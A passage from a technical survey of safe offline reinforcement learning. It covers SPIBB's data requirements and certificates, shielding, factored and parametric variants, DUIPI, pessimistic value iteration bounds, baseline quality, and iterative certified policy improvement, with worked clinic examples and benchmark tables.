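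If the shield blocks action 4 in the four-action state, the shielded baseline becomes (0.433, 0.333, 0.233, 0), and SPIBB turns it into (0, 0.767, 0.233, 0). The new policy takes action 3 more often than the original baseline did, even though the log contains only eight trials of it. Any guarantee of improvement is therefore only relative to the shielded baseline, which can be worse than the original. The original baseline also collected the log, so the proof of SPIBB's theorem does not carry over directly.

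The limit θ applies to each action separately and ignores the risks taken before it. An action passes if there is some safe enough way to continue, but the policy does not have to continue that way. Suppose θ = 0.2 and a policy takes ten actions, each with a 10% chance of immediate disaster and no further danger if the agent acts safely afterwards. Every action passes the shield, but the chance of a disaster over the ten actions is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Where no action meets the limit, Galesloot and colleagues allow the ones that come closest, and the guarantee no longer applies.

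Tests of shielded SPIBB covered four problems, with 1,000 repetitions each: random problems with traps, Wet Chicken, a slippery grid with holes, and a simplified Pacman with about 118,000 states. Shielding improved average performance on small logs and generally improved the worst 1% of repetitions by more. In Pacman, the worst 1% with a shield did better than the average without one at every log size. On large logs, SPIBB performed similarly with and without a shield.

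Part of this gain comes from the extra information given to the shielded methods about which states were unsafe and which transitions were possible. With little data, the intervals are wide, so the shield may block rewarding actions that carry only a small risk. As the log grows, the intervals narrow and the same θ allows more actions, which made the shielded baseline worse in some of the problems.

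## How much data a certificate needs

SPIBB's safety theorem holds for any count threshold N∧, but a low threshold gives a large slack. To find the threshold that a chosen slack ζ requires, one can solve the theorem for N∧, as Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, do:

N∧ = 32 V² ln(2 |S| |A| 2^|S| / δ) / (ζ² (1 − γ)²).

V is again the largest possible size of a return, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The formula leaves out the estimated gain, which is unknown before training.

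### What each factor costs

The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of entries, so halving ζ takes four times as much data. The amount of data needed depends only on the ratio of V to ζ, so a slack of 1% of V takes 100 times as much as a slack of 10%.

The factor (1 − γ)² reflects the length of the problem. About 1/(1 − γ) steps count towards the return, and errors in the estimated model can add up over them. Raising γ from 0.95 to 0.99 lengthens the problem from about 20 steps to about 100 and multiplies the data required by 25. If the reward per step stays the same, V also grows fivefold, so keeping the same ζ takes 625 times as much data in total.

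Reducing the failure probability δ takes much less additional data, because δ appears only inside the logarithm. With 25 states and five actions, lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the data requirement by about 15%.

The number of states matters because the proof requires the estimated probabilities of all next states to be accurate at the same time. The total absolute difference between two distributions is twice the largest difference in the probability they give to any group of next states. With |S| states there are 2^|S| such groups, and the proof divides δ among them. The number of entries needed per state-action pair grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, which is about 0.69|S|, so it is roughly proportional to the number of states. The number of pairs also grows with the number of states, so a log that covers every pair has to grow with the square of the number of states.

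Laroche and colleagues give a similar formula for plain optimisation, with 8 in place of 32, so it needs only a quarter as many entries per state-action pair. It guarantees a policy within ζ of the best possible one, not just of the baseline. But every pair must have that many entries, whereas SPIBB needs them only for the pairs it changes.

### The river task

Wet Chicken, the waterfall task that Scholl and colleagues used, shows how large these numbers get. The boat can be in 25 positions and has five actions: drift, hold, paddle back, go left or go right. With V = 20, γ = 0.95, ζ = 8 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 25.85 and

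N∧ = 32 × 20² × 25.85 / (8² × 0.05²) ≈ 2.07 million

entries for each state-action pair. Scholl and colleagues print 1,832,114, which is what the formula gives for δ = 0.95. Neither number is practical. In their main benchmark, the baseline takes each action other than its preferred one only 2% of the time. The boat would have to visit a position more than 100 million times before SPIBB could switch to one of those actions there.

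Even this much data would give only a weak certificate. The baseline earns 29.5 in the version of the task that Scholl and colleagues used to test the bounds, so with a slack of 8 the new policy could earn as little as 21.5, barely more than the 20.7 earned by choosing every action at random. The best possible policy earns 43.1.

Counting the estimated gain reduces the requirement, but only to about 715,000 entries per pair. The best policy beats the baseline by 13.6, so certifying any improvement requires an error term below about that amount. Scholl and colleagues set N∧ to 7 in their performance experiments.

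### Certified bounds and actual performance

Scholl and colleagues also ran Wet Chicken at settings chosen to give meaningful bounds. They left out SPIBB because it would have returned the baseline unless the log had far more than ten million entries. They tested their repaired version of Soft-SPIBB, which uses an error budget b to limit changes to the baseline and guarantees that the new policy falls short of it by at most bG/(1 − γ). With G = 40 and γ = 0.95, a budget of 0.01 allows a shortfall of 8. The performance experiments used a budget of 1, which would allow a shortfall of 800 in a task where returns lie between 0 and 80.

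The table compares the certified lower bounds with the mean performance over the worst 1% of 10,000 repetitions. Soft-SPIBB appears twice, once with Hoeffding's inequality and once with an inequality that also uses the variance of the logged returns.

| Logged steps | Soft-SPIBB, certified | Worst 1%, Hoeffding | Worst 1%, variance-based | DUIPI, certified | Worst 1%, DUIPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
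| 5,000 | 21.5 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 25.2 | 29.7 |
| 10,000 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 26.5 | 29.7 |
| 50,000 | 21.5 | 30.1 | 30.3 | 28.2 | 29.7 |
| 100,000 | 21.5 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 29.5 | 30.1 |
| 500,000 | 21.5 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 37.2 | 37.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 21.5 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 37.6 | 38.0 |

Soft-SPIBB's certified bound stays at 21.5 because the budget fixes it in advance. More data only lets the method change the policy more within that budget. With a million steps, the worst 1% of its policies earned over ten more than the bound. The settings allowed the bounds to fail in 1% of repetitions, but they never failed. Scholl and colleagues take this as a sign that the bounds may be too loose.

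The effects of tightening the certificate were consistent with the formula. Halving the slack to 4 lowered the worst-1% performance at a million steps from 32.1 to 30.9 with Hoeffding's inequality, and from 35.4 to 33.2 with the variance-based one. Reducing δ to 0.001 instead lowered it only to 31.9 and 34.9, respectively.

DUIPI (diagonal approximation of uncertainty incorporating policy iteration) has by far the tightest bound and is the only method in the table that certifies an improvement on the baseline. It does so at 500,000 steps, an average of 4,000 entries per state-action pair. At 50,000 steps or fewer, it only reproduces the baseline with the random actions removed.

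DUIPI estimates a variance for each action's value by carrying the uncertainty in the estimated transition probabilities and rewards back to the values of earlier actions. It then subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation (2.33 for 99% confidence) from each value and favors actions for which the result is high. DUIPI adds variances, which assumes that errors are independent and so partly cancel, whereas SPIBB's theorem has to allow for the largest plausible errors all pushing in the same direction.

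The bound therefore depends on several approximations:

- The variance calculation treats the value as a linear function of the estimated quantities, which is accurate only for small errors.
- It ignores correlations between the errors of different state-action pairs. If these errors tend to go in the same direction, the true uncertainty is larger than the estimate.
- It assumes that action values follow a normal distribution.
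- It needs a prior belief about the transition probabilities.

DUIPI is at best semi-safe in the terminology of Thomas and colleagues. The original version could also choose actions that never appeared in the log, so Scholl and colleagues added a rule against this wherever another action was available. DUIPI did poorly in their performance experiments on Wet Chicken, which used a smaller multiple of the standard deviation, apparently because it had trouble estimating the variance. The close match in the table is encouraging, but it comes from one small task, so the approximations may not hold elsewhere.

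### Turning every outcome into yes-or-no questions

Wienhöft and colleagues reduce the data requirement without adding such approximations. The requirement includes the term 2^|S| because an action could lead to any state. They remove this term by rewriting each action as a chain of steps that have only two possible outcomes.

Suppose an action leads to states A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In the rewritten problem, the action leads to A with probability 0.5 and otherwise to an auxiliary state. From there, the next state is B with probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and C with probability 0.4, so the overall probability of C is still 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Auxiliary states give no reward, offer no choice of action and add no discounting, so every policy has the same performance as in the original problem.

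The log can be rewritten in the same way. If 100 entries led to A 50 times, to B 30 times and to C 20 times, the first question (A or not?) has 100 answers and the second (B or C?) has 50. This adds no information, and each policy keeps the same value under the estimated model. The rewriting happens only in the proof, so SPIBB runs unchanged.

With two outcomes per step, the factor 2^|S| becomes 2² = 4. The auxiliary states add more state-action pairs, for which the proof allows up to |S|²|A|². The new requirement is

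N∧ = 32 V² ln(8 |S|² |A|² / δ) / (ζ² (1 − γ)²),

which grows with the logarithm of the number of states. The table applies both formulas to problems with four actions, V = 1, γ = 0.95 and ζ = δ = 0.1.

| States | Entries per pair, original formula | Entries per pair, two outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 32 million | 17 million |
| 100 | 100 million | 21 million |
| 1,000 | 902 million | 27 million |
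| 10,000 | 8.9 billion | 33 million |

The saving is very large for large problems but modest for small ones. In Wet Chicken, the requirement falls from 2.07 million to 1.18 million. If a problem has very few states and many actions, the original formula can give the lower requirement.

Wienhöft and colleagues reduce the data requirement further by treating each two-outcome step as a coin flip with an unknown probability. They use the beta distribution, rather than a general inequality, to infer that probability from the log, assuming all values were equally likely beforehand. Even so, a problem with 100 states needs more than 10 million entries per pair, which they call infeasible in practice.

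They therefore tested the new bounds indirectly. They ran SPIBB with a practical threshold, calculated its slack from the original theorem, and found the lower thresholds that give the same slack under the new bounds. On the five-by-five grid, for example, the original theorem gives a slack of 128 at a threshold of 20, and the two-outcome formula gives the same slack at a threshold of 12.

Over 1,000 repetitions on each of three tasks, the lower thresholds let SPIBB improve on the baseline with less data. On the grid, the beta version needed about half as much. But a slack of 128 rules out no policy on the grid, so matching that slack does not justify either threshold. The experiment shows that the lower thresholds worked well in these tasks, and the theorem gives only the ratio between the old and new thresholds.

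### Using known structure

Another way to save data is to use each log entry for several states. *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Simão, 2023) does this for factored problems, in which several variables describe the state and each depends on only a few others. For example, a controller might manage the temperatures of three rooms. If the first room shares a wall only with the second, its next temperature does not depend directly on the third room's. To predict it, the controller can use all entries with matching temperatures in the first two rooms, whatever the temperature in the third.

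Simão's version of SPIBB counts entries for each variable and the values that influence it. To keep the total error in the transition probabilities below ε, each such count must reach

(2n² / ε²) · ln(|Q| 2^d / δ),

where n is the number of variables, d is the number of values a variable can take, and |Q| is the number of separate distributions to estimate. The corresponding number without the structure is (2/ε²) · ln(|S| |A| 2^|S| / δ). The exponent falls from the number of states to the number of values of one variable. In return, the formula gains a factor of n², because the errors of the separate variables add up.

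One of Simão's test problems is a ring of eight computers, each either working or not, which makes 256 states. An administrator has nine actions. Suppose each computer's next condition depends on its present condition and those of its two neighbours. At δ = 0.05, the factored formula then requires 3.7 times as many log entries per count as the unfactored one, but each entry counts for 32 states. If the log covers the states evenly, factoring reduces the data needed almost ninefold.

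Simão also tested the method on a taxi problem with 500 states and six actions. The factored version began to improve on the baseline with 20 logged runs, while ordinary SPIBB needed 50. The table shows the results with 50 runs, across 1,000 repetitions.

| Method | Mean return | 1st percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −25.9 | −27.1 |
| SPIBB | −24.4 | −26.5 |
| Factored SPIBB | −5.9 | −9.7 |
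| Relaxed variant of SPIBB | −16.6 | −19.7 |
| Factored relaxed variant | −1.1 | −4.3 |
| Plain optimisation | −16.4 | −27.2 |
| Factored plain optimisation | 5.6 | −4.7 |

At this log size, knowing the structure helped more than caution did. Factored plain optimisation had the best mean and outperformed factored SPIBB even at the 1st percentile. But with only a few logged runs, it produced policies worse than the baseline.

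Structure also helps when the baseline is deterministic, since its log then gives ordinary SPIBB no basis for changing the policy. A factored model can estimate the effect of an untried action from other states where the baseline took it. When Simão used a deterministic baseline on the computer ring, only the factored methods improved on that baseline.

These savings require knowing which variables influence which. If an expert overlooks a dependence, the method pools entries that follow different probabilities, and the certificate no longer holds. Simão also gives versions that learn the structure from the log, provided one knows the maximum number of variables that can influence any other. In problems that separate well into independent parts, these versions needed less data than ordinary SPIBB and came close to the version that is given the structure.

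Engelen and colleagues instead use the knowledge that the same unknown probability applies in many places. On a slippery grid, for instance, the chance of slipping may be the same in every square. Their parametric SPIBB adds up the log entries for all state-action pairs that share the same probabilities and compares the total with N∧. The threshold and safety proof stay the same, but a much shorter log can reach the threshold. On the grid and in a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent, this made SPIBB more than 100 times as data-efficient.

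Removing some actions before looking at any data can also reduce how much data is needed. If the rewards and the possible transitions are known, one can calculate the best and worst returns that each action could lead to. An action whose best case is worse than another action's worst case can never be optimal. Removing such actions improved data efficiency by up to a factor of 100, but had an effect in only two of the five test problems. A more precise version proved impractical, since one solver took six hours to check a single state-action pair and another had not finished after twelve.

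But pooling also lets one wrong estimate affect many states. In three of the five problems, some repetitions ended with policies worse than the baseline, and the losses were larger with pooling than without. In rock-paper-scissors, raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 suppressed this effect while keeping most of the savings.

Engelen and colleagues note that all these losses stayed within the permitted slack. But that slack was about 2,895 in their taxi problem, and about 41 in rock-paper-scissors with a threshold of 200. No policy could have exceeded the slack in that game, because each round scores between −1 and 1, so total scores over 20 rounds can differ by at most 40.

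### What the working settings certify

The same problem affects the other settings that researchers use. The table lists the slack at δ = 0.05 for several of them. The first three figures come from SPIBB's original theorem, before subtracting the estimated gain, and the last two come from Engelen and colleagues.

| Task | N∧ | Slack | Largest possible difference in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-by-five grid | 20 | 128 | 1 |
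| Random problems with 50 states | 10 | 236 | 1 |
| Wet Chicken | 7 | 4,350 | 80 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 200 | 41 | 40 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 1,000 | 19 | 40 |

In the first four rows, even the worst possible policy satisfies the certificate. The certificate in the last row excludes some policies but still allows a loss of almost half the range. Galesloot and colleagues (2026) still describe the number of entries needed for a tight guarantee as prohibitively large.

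The evidence that SPIBB is safe at these thresholds is therefore experimental. It is solid within the range tested, since researchers generated thousands of logs for each task and computed or simulated the true performance of the resulting policies. When the baseline was good, SPIBB's worst policies were usually better than those of plain optimisation, but when the baseline was poor, plain optimisation could be safer. These results do not supply a δ or a ζ for a new problem. A hospital that runs SPIBB with N∧ = 7 can cite the method's good results on simulated grids and rivers, but it has to judge how similar its own problem is to those tasks.

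The hospital also cannot choose its threshold the way the researchers did. Scholl and colleagues picked the value that performed best in each benchmark. Simão searched for the lowest thresholds that remained safe. In the taxi problem, these were 10 for ordinary SPIBB and 20 for the factored version, while on the computer ring they were 50 and 10. Both searches relied on the policies' true performance, which a hospital with a single log cannot observe. On the computer ring, the theoretical formula gives a higher threshold for the factored version than for ordinary SPIBB, but the search found a lower one.

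One way to get a usable certificate is to train a policy with SPIBB and then test it on logged runs that were not used in training. The guarantee then comes from the test and does not depend on N∧. Because SPIBB copies the baseline in many states, the importance weights also stay closer to 1, although over long runs they can still vary too much for the test to certify anything.

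## How much improvement the guarantees leave room for

A hospital that trains a policy with SPIBB and then tests it on held-out runs may still end up with the policy it started with, leaving its patients neither worse nor better off. How much improvement they missed depends on how much better a policy could have been, and on how much of that improvement the logged data could have supported.

### Where the possible improvement goes

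Let J(best) be the performance of the best possible policy. Let J(covered) be the best performance of any policy that avoids actions the baseline never takes in the same state. The distance from the baseline to the best policy then splits up as

J(best) − J(baseline) = [J(new) − J(baseline)] + [J(covered) − J(new)] + [J(best) − J(covered)].

From left to right, these are the realised gain, the gain given up to caution, and the gain that cannot be learned from the log. The gain given up to caution includes some bad luck, because even a method with no caution can pick the wrong action from a small log. The amount given up shrinks as the log grows, but the gain that cannot be learned from the log stays the same, because a longer log from the same baseline contains no new kinds of action.

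Suppose a clinic gives treatment A to 90% of its patients and B to the other 10%, and never uses C. The true success rates are 0.5 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.95 for C, so the baseline policy's success rate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.52. Always using B would raise it by 0.18, and always using C would raise it by 0.43. The clinic's log has no data on C, so it contains no evidence for the additional 0.25.

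How much of the 0.18 can the clinic certify? Hoeffding's inequality, in the two-sided form given in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, puts the average of n results within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the true rate with probability 1 − δ. Here δ = 0.05 has to cover two treatments, so each gets half of it and the margin is √(ln(80)/(2n)). To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that each sample average happens to equal the true rate. A full switch to B changes the treatment of 90% of patients, so the certified gain is

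0.9 × [(0.7 − margin for B) − (0.5 + margin for A)].

| Logged patients | Margin for A | Margin for B | Certified gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.049 | 0.148 | 0.002 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.016 | 0.047 | 0.124 | 0.18 |
| 100,000 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.162 | 0.18 |

With 1,000 patients, the clinic can certify almost none of the improvement, but if it switches, it still gets the full 0.18. With fewer than about 974, the certified gain is negative, so the clinic keeps the baseline and forgoes the full 0.18. Real sample averages vary, so without the simplifying assumption, the clinic can certify the switch only about half the time with a log of 1,000 patients, and roughly 95% of the time with 2,000.

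No number of logged patients is enough to certify C. The clinic never used C, so the logs would be the same even if C cured nobody, and its worst-case cure rate is always zero. A little variation in the baseline would make certification possible. If the clinic had given C instead of A to 1% of its patients, a log of about 1,650 patients, with 16 or 17 on C, would be enough to certify that always using C beats the baseline (under the same assumption about sample averages).

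An assumption can also replace the missing trials. Suppose A, B and C are one, two and three units of the same drug, and the clinic assumes that the success rate rises in a straight line with the dose. The estimate for C is then 0.9, and data from 10,000 patients are enough to certify a gain of 0.26 from switching to it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* describes the general case. When values are linear in known features, the log needs to cover only the directions in which those features vary, so it can support a policy whose actions it does not contain. But the certificate depends on the straight-line assumption, and if three units of the drug were toxic, the log would not show it.

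### A bound on the loss relative to the best policy

Petrik and colleagues prove how far their method, which maximises the worst-case advantage over the baseline, can fall short of the best policy:

J(best) − J(new) ≤ min{ (2γR / (1 − γ)²) · (E_best + E_baseline), J(best) − J(baseline) }.

E_best is the average transition error bound e(s, a) over the states and actions that the best policy visits, and E_baseline is the same average for the baseline. R is again the largest possible reward. The second term in the minimum restates the safety guarantee, since a policy no worse than the baseline cannot lose more than the baseline does.

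Their bound for plain optimisation has the same multiplier but uses the largest error anywhere in the problem. Replacing the maximum with averages helps when the log is uneven, because a badly logged action then matters only as far as the best policy or the baseline uses it. But if the errors are equal everywhere, the two averages add up to twice the maximum, and the averaged bound is twice as loose as the one for plain optimisation. The errors must still be tiny, since at γ = 0.95 the averaged bound is uninformative unless the two averages sum to less than about 0.053. If the best policy often uses an action with no log entries, like treatment C, only the safety guarantee remains.

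Petrik and colleagues also show that the bound is tight, using a problem with one decision. The baseline's action returns 1 and the alternative returns 1 + 2ε, but the log leaves an uncertainty of ε about each. Both actions return 1 + ε in one environment consistent with the log. The alternative's worst-case advantage is therefore zero, so the baseline is a valid solution and the method can choose it. The loss is then 2ε, exactly what the bound allows. The clinic is in the same situation at about 974 patients, where the margins for A and B add up to the true difference of 0.2.

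This loss is part of the improvement given up for caution, and more data would remove it. But for a given log, no proof could guarantee a smaller loss without further assumptions.

### Joining parts of different runs

The clinic made one decision per patient. With several decisions, a new policy can do better than every run in the log.

Suppose a treatment has ten stages. At each stage, one action earns 1 and the other earns 0, and earlier choices don't affect later stages. The baseline picks between them with a fair coin flip, so it earns 5 on average. In a log of 100 runs, the best run usually earns 8 or 9, and the chance that any run earns 10 is 9%. But the log contains about 50 trials of each action at each stage, so a method that estimates the value of each action separately at each stage will easily identify the better action at all ten stages and earn 10.

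This works because the runs pass through the same states. The learner can combine the first stage of one run with the second stage of another, and the Markov property guarantees that the combination is valid. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* compares the resulting error bounds. When an estimate reweights whole runs, its error grows with the square root of Cᴴ, where C is the largest ratio between the new and old action probabilities and H is the number of steps. When the estimate uses states, the largest ratio between how often the new policy visits a state-action pair and how often the log contains it replaces Cᴴ. In the ten-stage treatment, Cᴴ is 1,024 and the ratio that replaces it is 2.

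The held-out test from *High Confidence Policy Improvement* reweights whole runs, so it cannot use runs that match only part of such a joined policy. It gives a perfect run a weight of 1,024 and every other run a weight of zero. In 91% of logs with 100 runs there is no perfect run, so the test estimates a return of zero for a policy that earns 10. A log can therefore contain enough information to find a policy but be far too short to certify it with this test.

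Joining cannot supply a step that no run contains, so it would not help with treatment C. It also requires the recorded state to include everything that affects later results. Suppose one drug works best at the first stage and another at the second, but doctors have never combined them because they are dangerous together. If the state recorded after the first stage is only "stable", the estimated model joins the two drugs and predicts an excellent result. A wider margin or a longer log would not correct this, because the error is in the definition of the state.

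In problems too large for counting, a neural network or another function has to estimate the values, and joining becomes less reliable. Fitted Q-evaluation, a common method, repeatedly fits a function to the logged reward plus the previous function's value of the next state. Its guarantees usually assume Bellman completeness, meaning that the family of functions contains the exact result of every such update. Containing the true value function is not enough. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* cites a proof that without completeness the method can diverge even with infinite data, exact fitting and a one-parameter family. A larger family may not help, because the updates of its additional functions may fall outside it.

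### Competing with the best covered policy

The log must cover a good policy for a learner to find it, but coverage is not sufficient. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of offline reinforcement learning, notes that a learner can choose another policy over the optimal one even when the log covers the optimal one, because an alternative with little data looks better. Its remedy is pessimism, which lowers the estimated value of actions with little data.

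Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, prove a performance guarantee for pessimistic value iteration, which works backwards from the last of H steps. For each state and action, the method estimates the reward plus the value of the next state, then subtracts a penalty Γ(s, a). The penalty must be at least as large as the estimation error for all states, actions and steps at once, with probability 1 − δ. The new policy takes the action with the highest penalised value.

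Let ι(s, a) be the amount by which the penalised value falls below what it would be without estimation error or penalty. If the penalties are large enough, ι lies between 0 and 2Γ. For any other policy π,

J(π) − J(new) ≤ Σ E_π[ι] − Σ E_new[ι] ≤ 2 Σ E_π[Γ],

where the sums run over the H steps and E_π is the average over the states and actions that π visits. The term Σ E_new[ι] is the important one. Without the penalty, ι can be negative, and it tends to be negative exactly where the new policy goes, since the policy chose those actions for their high estimates. Jin and colleagues call this effect spurious correlation. The penalty makes ι non-negative, and the term can then only reduce the loss.

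The remainder depends on how well the log covers π, and poorly logged actions that π would not take do not affect it. Jin and colleagues state the result for the best policy, but the argument works for every π at once. The method therefore competes with whichever policy has the best combination of performance and coverage, and no one needs to identify that policy in advance.

Jin and colleagues also show that no method can do much better when rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features. Their upper bound for these problems matches a lower bound, apart from factors of d and H. They therefore describe the learned policy as the "best effort" that a given log permits, which is a little generous, because the lower bound concerns the hardest problems of this kind and a factor of H is not small when there are 120 hourly decisions. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement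 Learning with Pessimism* (2021) gives a lower bound that depends on the individual problem.

*Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓₚ Confidence Sets* (2022) summarises other, less encouraging lower bounds for problems that need function approximation. In these problems, the amount of data required can grow exponentially with the number of steps, depending on the coverage and on what the functions can represent. Researchers disagree about whether pessimism is essential. *Online Learning with Off-Policy Feedback* (2022) suggests that it may have no special role in offline learning, although it is still an effective way to get guarantees relative to a chosen policy.

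SPIBB has a similar property among the policies it allows, which copy the baseline on all rarely logged actions. A lemma by Laroche and colleagues implies that, with probability 1 − δ, SPIBB's policy is worse than the best allowed policy by at most 4Vε/(1 − γ), the same error term as in the safety theorem. As the log grows, more actions pass the count threshold N∧ and the allowed set expands. But the error term depends only on N∧, so it shrinks only if the user raises the threshold along with the amount of data.

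A method can compete with the best covered policy without certifying that its choice improves on the baseline. In the clinic, a pessimistic method compares the lower limits for A and B. If the sample averages equal the true rates, it chooses B, the better treatment, once there are about 244 patients. Proving that B beats the baseline takes about 974 patients, because the proof has to allow for A's true rate being higher than its sample average.

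With fewer than 244 patients, the pessimistic method always chooses A, which has the narrower margin. Its return is then 0.5, slightly less than the baseline's 0.52. Relative pessimism penalises the difference from the baseline instead of the return. It avoids this loss by keeping the baseline.

### Weak and strong baselines

Laroche and colleagues tested how the quality of the baseline affects the cost of caution. They generated random problems with 50 states and four actions, in which each action could lead to four different states. Reaching a goal state earned a reward of 1, and they placed the goal where it was hardest to reach. For each problem they built baselines with performance

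J(baseline) = η J(best) + (1 − η) J(random),

where J(random) is the performance of choosing every action with equal probability. A baseline with η = 0.1 is barely better than random, and one with η = 0.9 is close to the best. To build a baseline, they softened the best policy so that it sometimes took other actions. They then repeatedly moved a probability of 0.1 from the best action to another one in some random state, until performance had dropped to the target. The logs contained between 10 and 2,000 runs.

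With η = 0.1, the reward-adjusted method and plain optimisation performed best, both on average and in safety. Both versions of SPIBB were too cautious on small logs but caught up on larger ones. With η = 0.9, the relaxed variant of SPIBB performed best on average, followed by the reward-adjusted method and then SPIBB, with plain optimisation close behind. The differences were much clearer in the worst 1% of repetitions, where only the two SPIBB methods were safe.

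When the baseline is weak, a mistake loses little performance relative to it. A weak baseline probably also helps plain optimisation by trying every action often, which gives the learner a more balanced log than a strong baseline would, since a strong baseline mostly repeats a few good actions.

Laroche and colleagues score policies on a scale where the baseline is 0 and the best policy is 1, which makes failures with strong baselines look worse than they are. At η = 0.9, the baseline covers 90% of the distance from random to best, and a new policy that scores −0.5 still covers 85%. At η = 0.1, the same loss would be a score of about −0.06. Laroche and colleagues note that −0.5 is still a good performance at η = 0.9, and that SPIBB's theorem allows losses of this kind.

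The experiment may also overstate SPIBB's advantage, because the baselines are degraded versions of the best policy, and copying them passes on some knowledge of the solution. Scholl and colleagues reduced this effect in their version of the benchmark by turning an ordinary state into a second goal after building the baseline. The restricted methods still did best in the worst 1% of repetitions when the logs were small.

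A random baseline is informative only if it reaches the states that matter. In a chain of 20 states where one action moves forward and the other ends the run, a coin-flipping baseline reaches the end about once in a million runs. Every action has a positive probability, so the log could in principle cover every state and action, but no realistic log would. *Behavior Prior Representation Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zang, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports theoretical results of this kind. If the data come from a policy chosen without knowledge of the problem, finding a nearly optimal policy can take an amount of data exponential in the number of states. The problem becomes tractable with well-chosen data, such as runs of a policy that is already good.

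Their own method uses the baseline's choices as hints about what matters in a state. It first trains a network to predict the logged actions, then learns a policy from the features this network learned. The method improved results on several benchmarks, but it failed to improve on a baseline that chose actions uniformly at random, because random actions contain no such hints.

### Average performance and the worst 1%

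Scholl and colleagues divide the methods into two classes. Some methods, including the reward-adjusted method, DUIPI and R-MIN, lower the estimated values of uncertain actions and then optimise freely. R-MIN gives every rarely logged action the lowest value possible in the problem. The others, including SPIBB and its relatives, keep the estimated values unchanged and restrict how far the policy may move from the baseline.

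Over 10,000 repetitions on the random problems with η = 0.9 and on the river task, Wet Chicken, methods that penalise values generally had the best averages, especially on large logs. Methods that restrict the policy generally did better in the worst 1% of repetitions, especially on small logs. The exception was DUIPI, which overtook the policy-restricting methods in the worst 1% on the random problems once the logs were large, but did poorly on the river task.

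Zang and colleagues prove guarantees for both classes that help to explain this pattern. For a restricted method, the new policy's gain is at least its estimated gain, minus the largest error in the estimated gain of any allowed policy. Tight restrictions keep that error small, but they also exclude good policies. For a method with penalised values, the gain is at least the difference between the lower bounds of the new policy and the baseline, minus the amount by which the baseline's own bound is too low. Such a method can search all policies, but its safety depends on the lower bounds being correct everywhere. (Both guarantees also subtract an error for imitating the baseline.)

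Restricting the new policy can limit how much it improves on the baseline. In the river task, the baseline takes a random action 10% of the time, which is usually a mistake. SPIBB has to copy those random actions wherever the log contains too few of them, while a method that penalises values can drop them.

However, a penalty has to be the right size. The best setting for the reward-adjusted method was 40 times as large on the river (2) as on the random problems (0.05). Rewards on the river are up to four times as large, which explains only a small part of the difference. SPIBB's best threshold changed much less, from 10 on the random problems to 7 on the river. The advantage in average performance may therefore be hard to reproduce on a real log, where nobody can tune the penalty against true performance.

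### When safety and improvement conflict

Safer methods often achieve more on average than plain optimisation. In the earlier example with ten barely tested alternatives, plain optimisation averages a cure rate of about 43%, while keeping the standard treatment gives 60%. Scholl and colleagues found that several cautious methods beat plain optimisation on average performance in both of their benchmarks, and Laroche and colleagues found the same on their five-by-five grid. Ignoring actions that look good only because of a lucky result improves the average as well as the worst case.

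In the clinic example, caution does sacrifice some improvement. With 100 logged patients, ten of them on B, plain optimisation picks B about 90% of the time. Its average gain is about 0.16, and at worst it picks A and loses 0.02. There is too little data for a certificate at δ = 0.05, so a clinic that insists on one gains nothing. A rule that only checks whether the new policy might be worse ignores how small the potential loss is and how large the potential gain is. Allowing a slack ζ of 0.02 would not fix this, because the margins are so wide that the data still cannot rule out a much larger loss from switching to B.

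How cautious a method is therefore matters more than whether it is cautious at all. The settings that raised average performance certify nothing, and those that gave a meaningful bound on the river task gave up much of the possible improvement. The best policy there beats the baseline by 13.6. Even with a million logged steps, the repaired Soft-SPIBB gained at most 5.9 of this in the worst 1% of repetitions, and DUIPI 8.5. The whole shortfall is due to caution, because the baseline tries every action on the river and the best policy could therefore be learned from a long enough log.

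## Repeating certified steps

A single certificate usually permits only a modest gain, but an organisation can repeat the procedure. It releases the certified policy, logs what happens, trains a new candidate on that log, then certifies and releases the candidate.

Repeating certified steps can reach policies that no single test could certify. In the earlier example with 120 doses, no log could be large enough to test a move from a 50% to a 90% chance of a high dose. The hospital can cover the same distance in eight moves of five percentage points. If it logs 10,000 new runs before each move, importance weighting reduces these to the equivalent of about 3,000 runs for the first test and about 970 for the last.

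Small steps bring small gains, which are harder to tell from noise. In the two-dose example, certifying a move from 0.5 to 0.9 with the t-test takes about 56 runs, while a move from 0.5 to 0.6 takes about 100. Most of this disadvantage disappears if the test estimates the difference between the two policies, as Liu and Xiong do, because the noise shrinks along with the step. The smaller move then takes about 22 runs.

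### The incremental algorithm

Thomas and colleagues call their version of the loop Daedalus, after the father in Greek myth who urged Icarus to be careful. It keeps a list of accepted policies, starting with only the initial one. Each round has four steps.

1. Run the listed policy with the highest estimated performance a fixed number of times.
2. Divide these runs between the training set and the test set.
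3. Choose a candidate using the training set and apply the held-out test.
4. If the candidate passes and looks better than every listed policy, add it to the list and empty the test set.

The experiments used the same threshold in every round. Each certificate therefore compares the new policy with the original baseline, so the fifth accepted policy could be worse than the fourth.

Emptying the test set wastes data, so the experiments used a variant, Daedalus2, that keeps every test run. The next candidate then depends indirectly on the old runs that help test it, because those runs helped decide which policy to release, and that policy generated training data that shaped the candidate. Thomas and colleagues expect this effect to be much smaller than the excess caution of the concentration inequality, but with reuse the proof holds only until the first change of policy. The results described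 earlier come from Daedalus2, and their low error rates suggest that reuse did little harm in those three problems.

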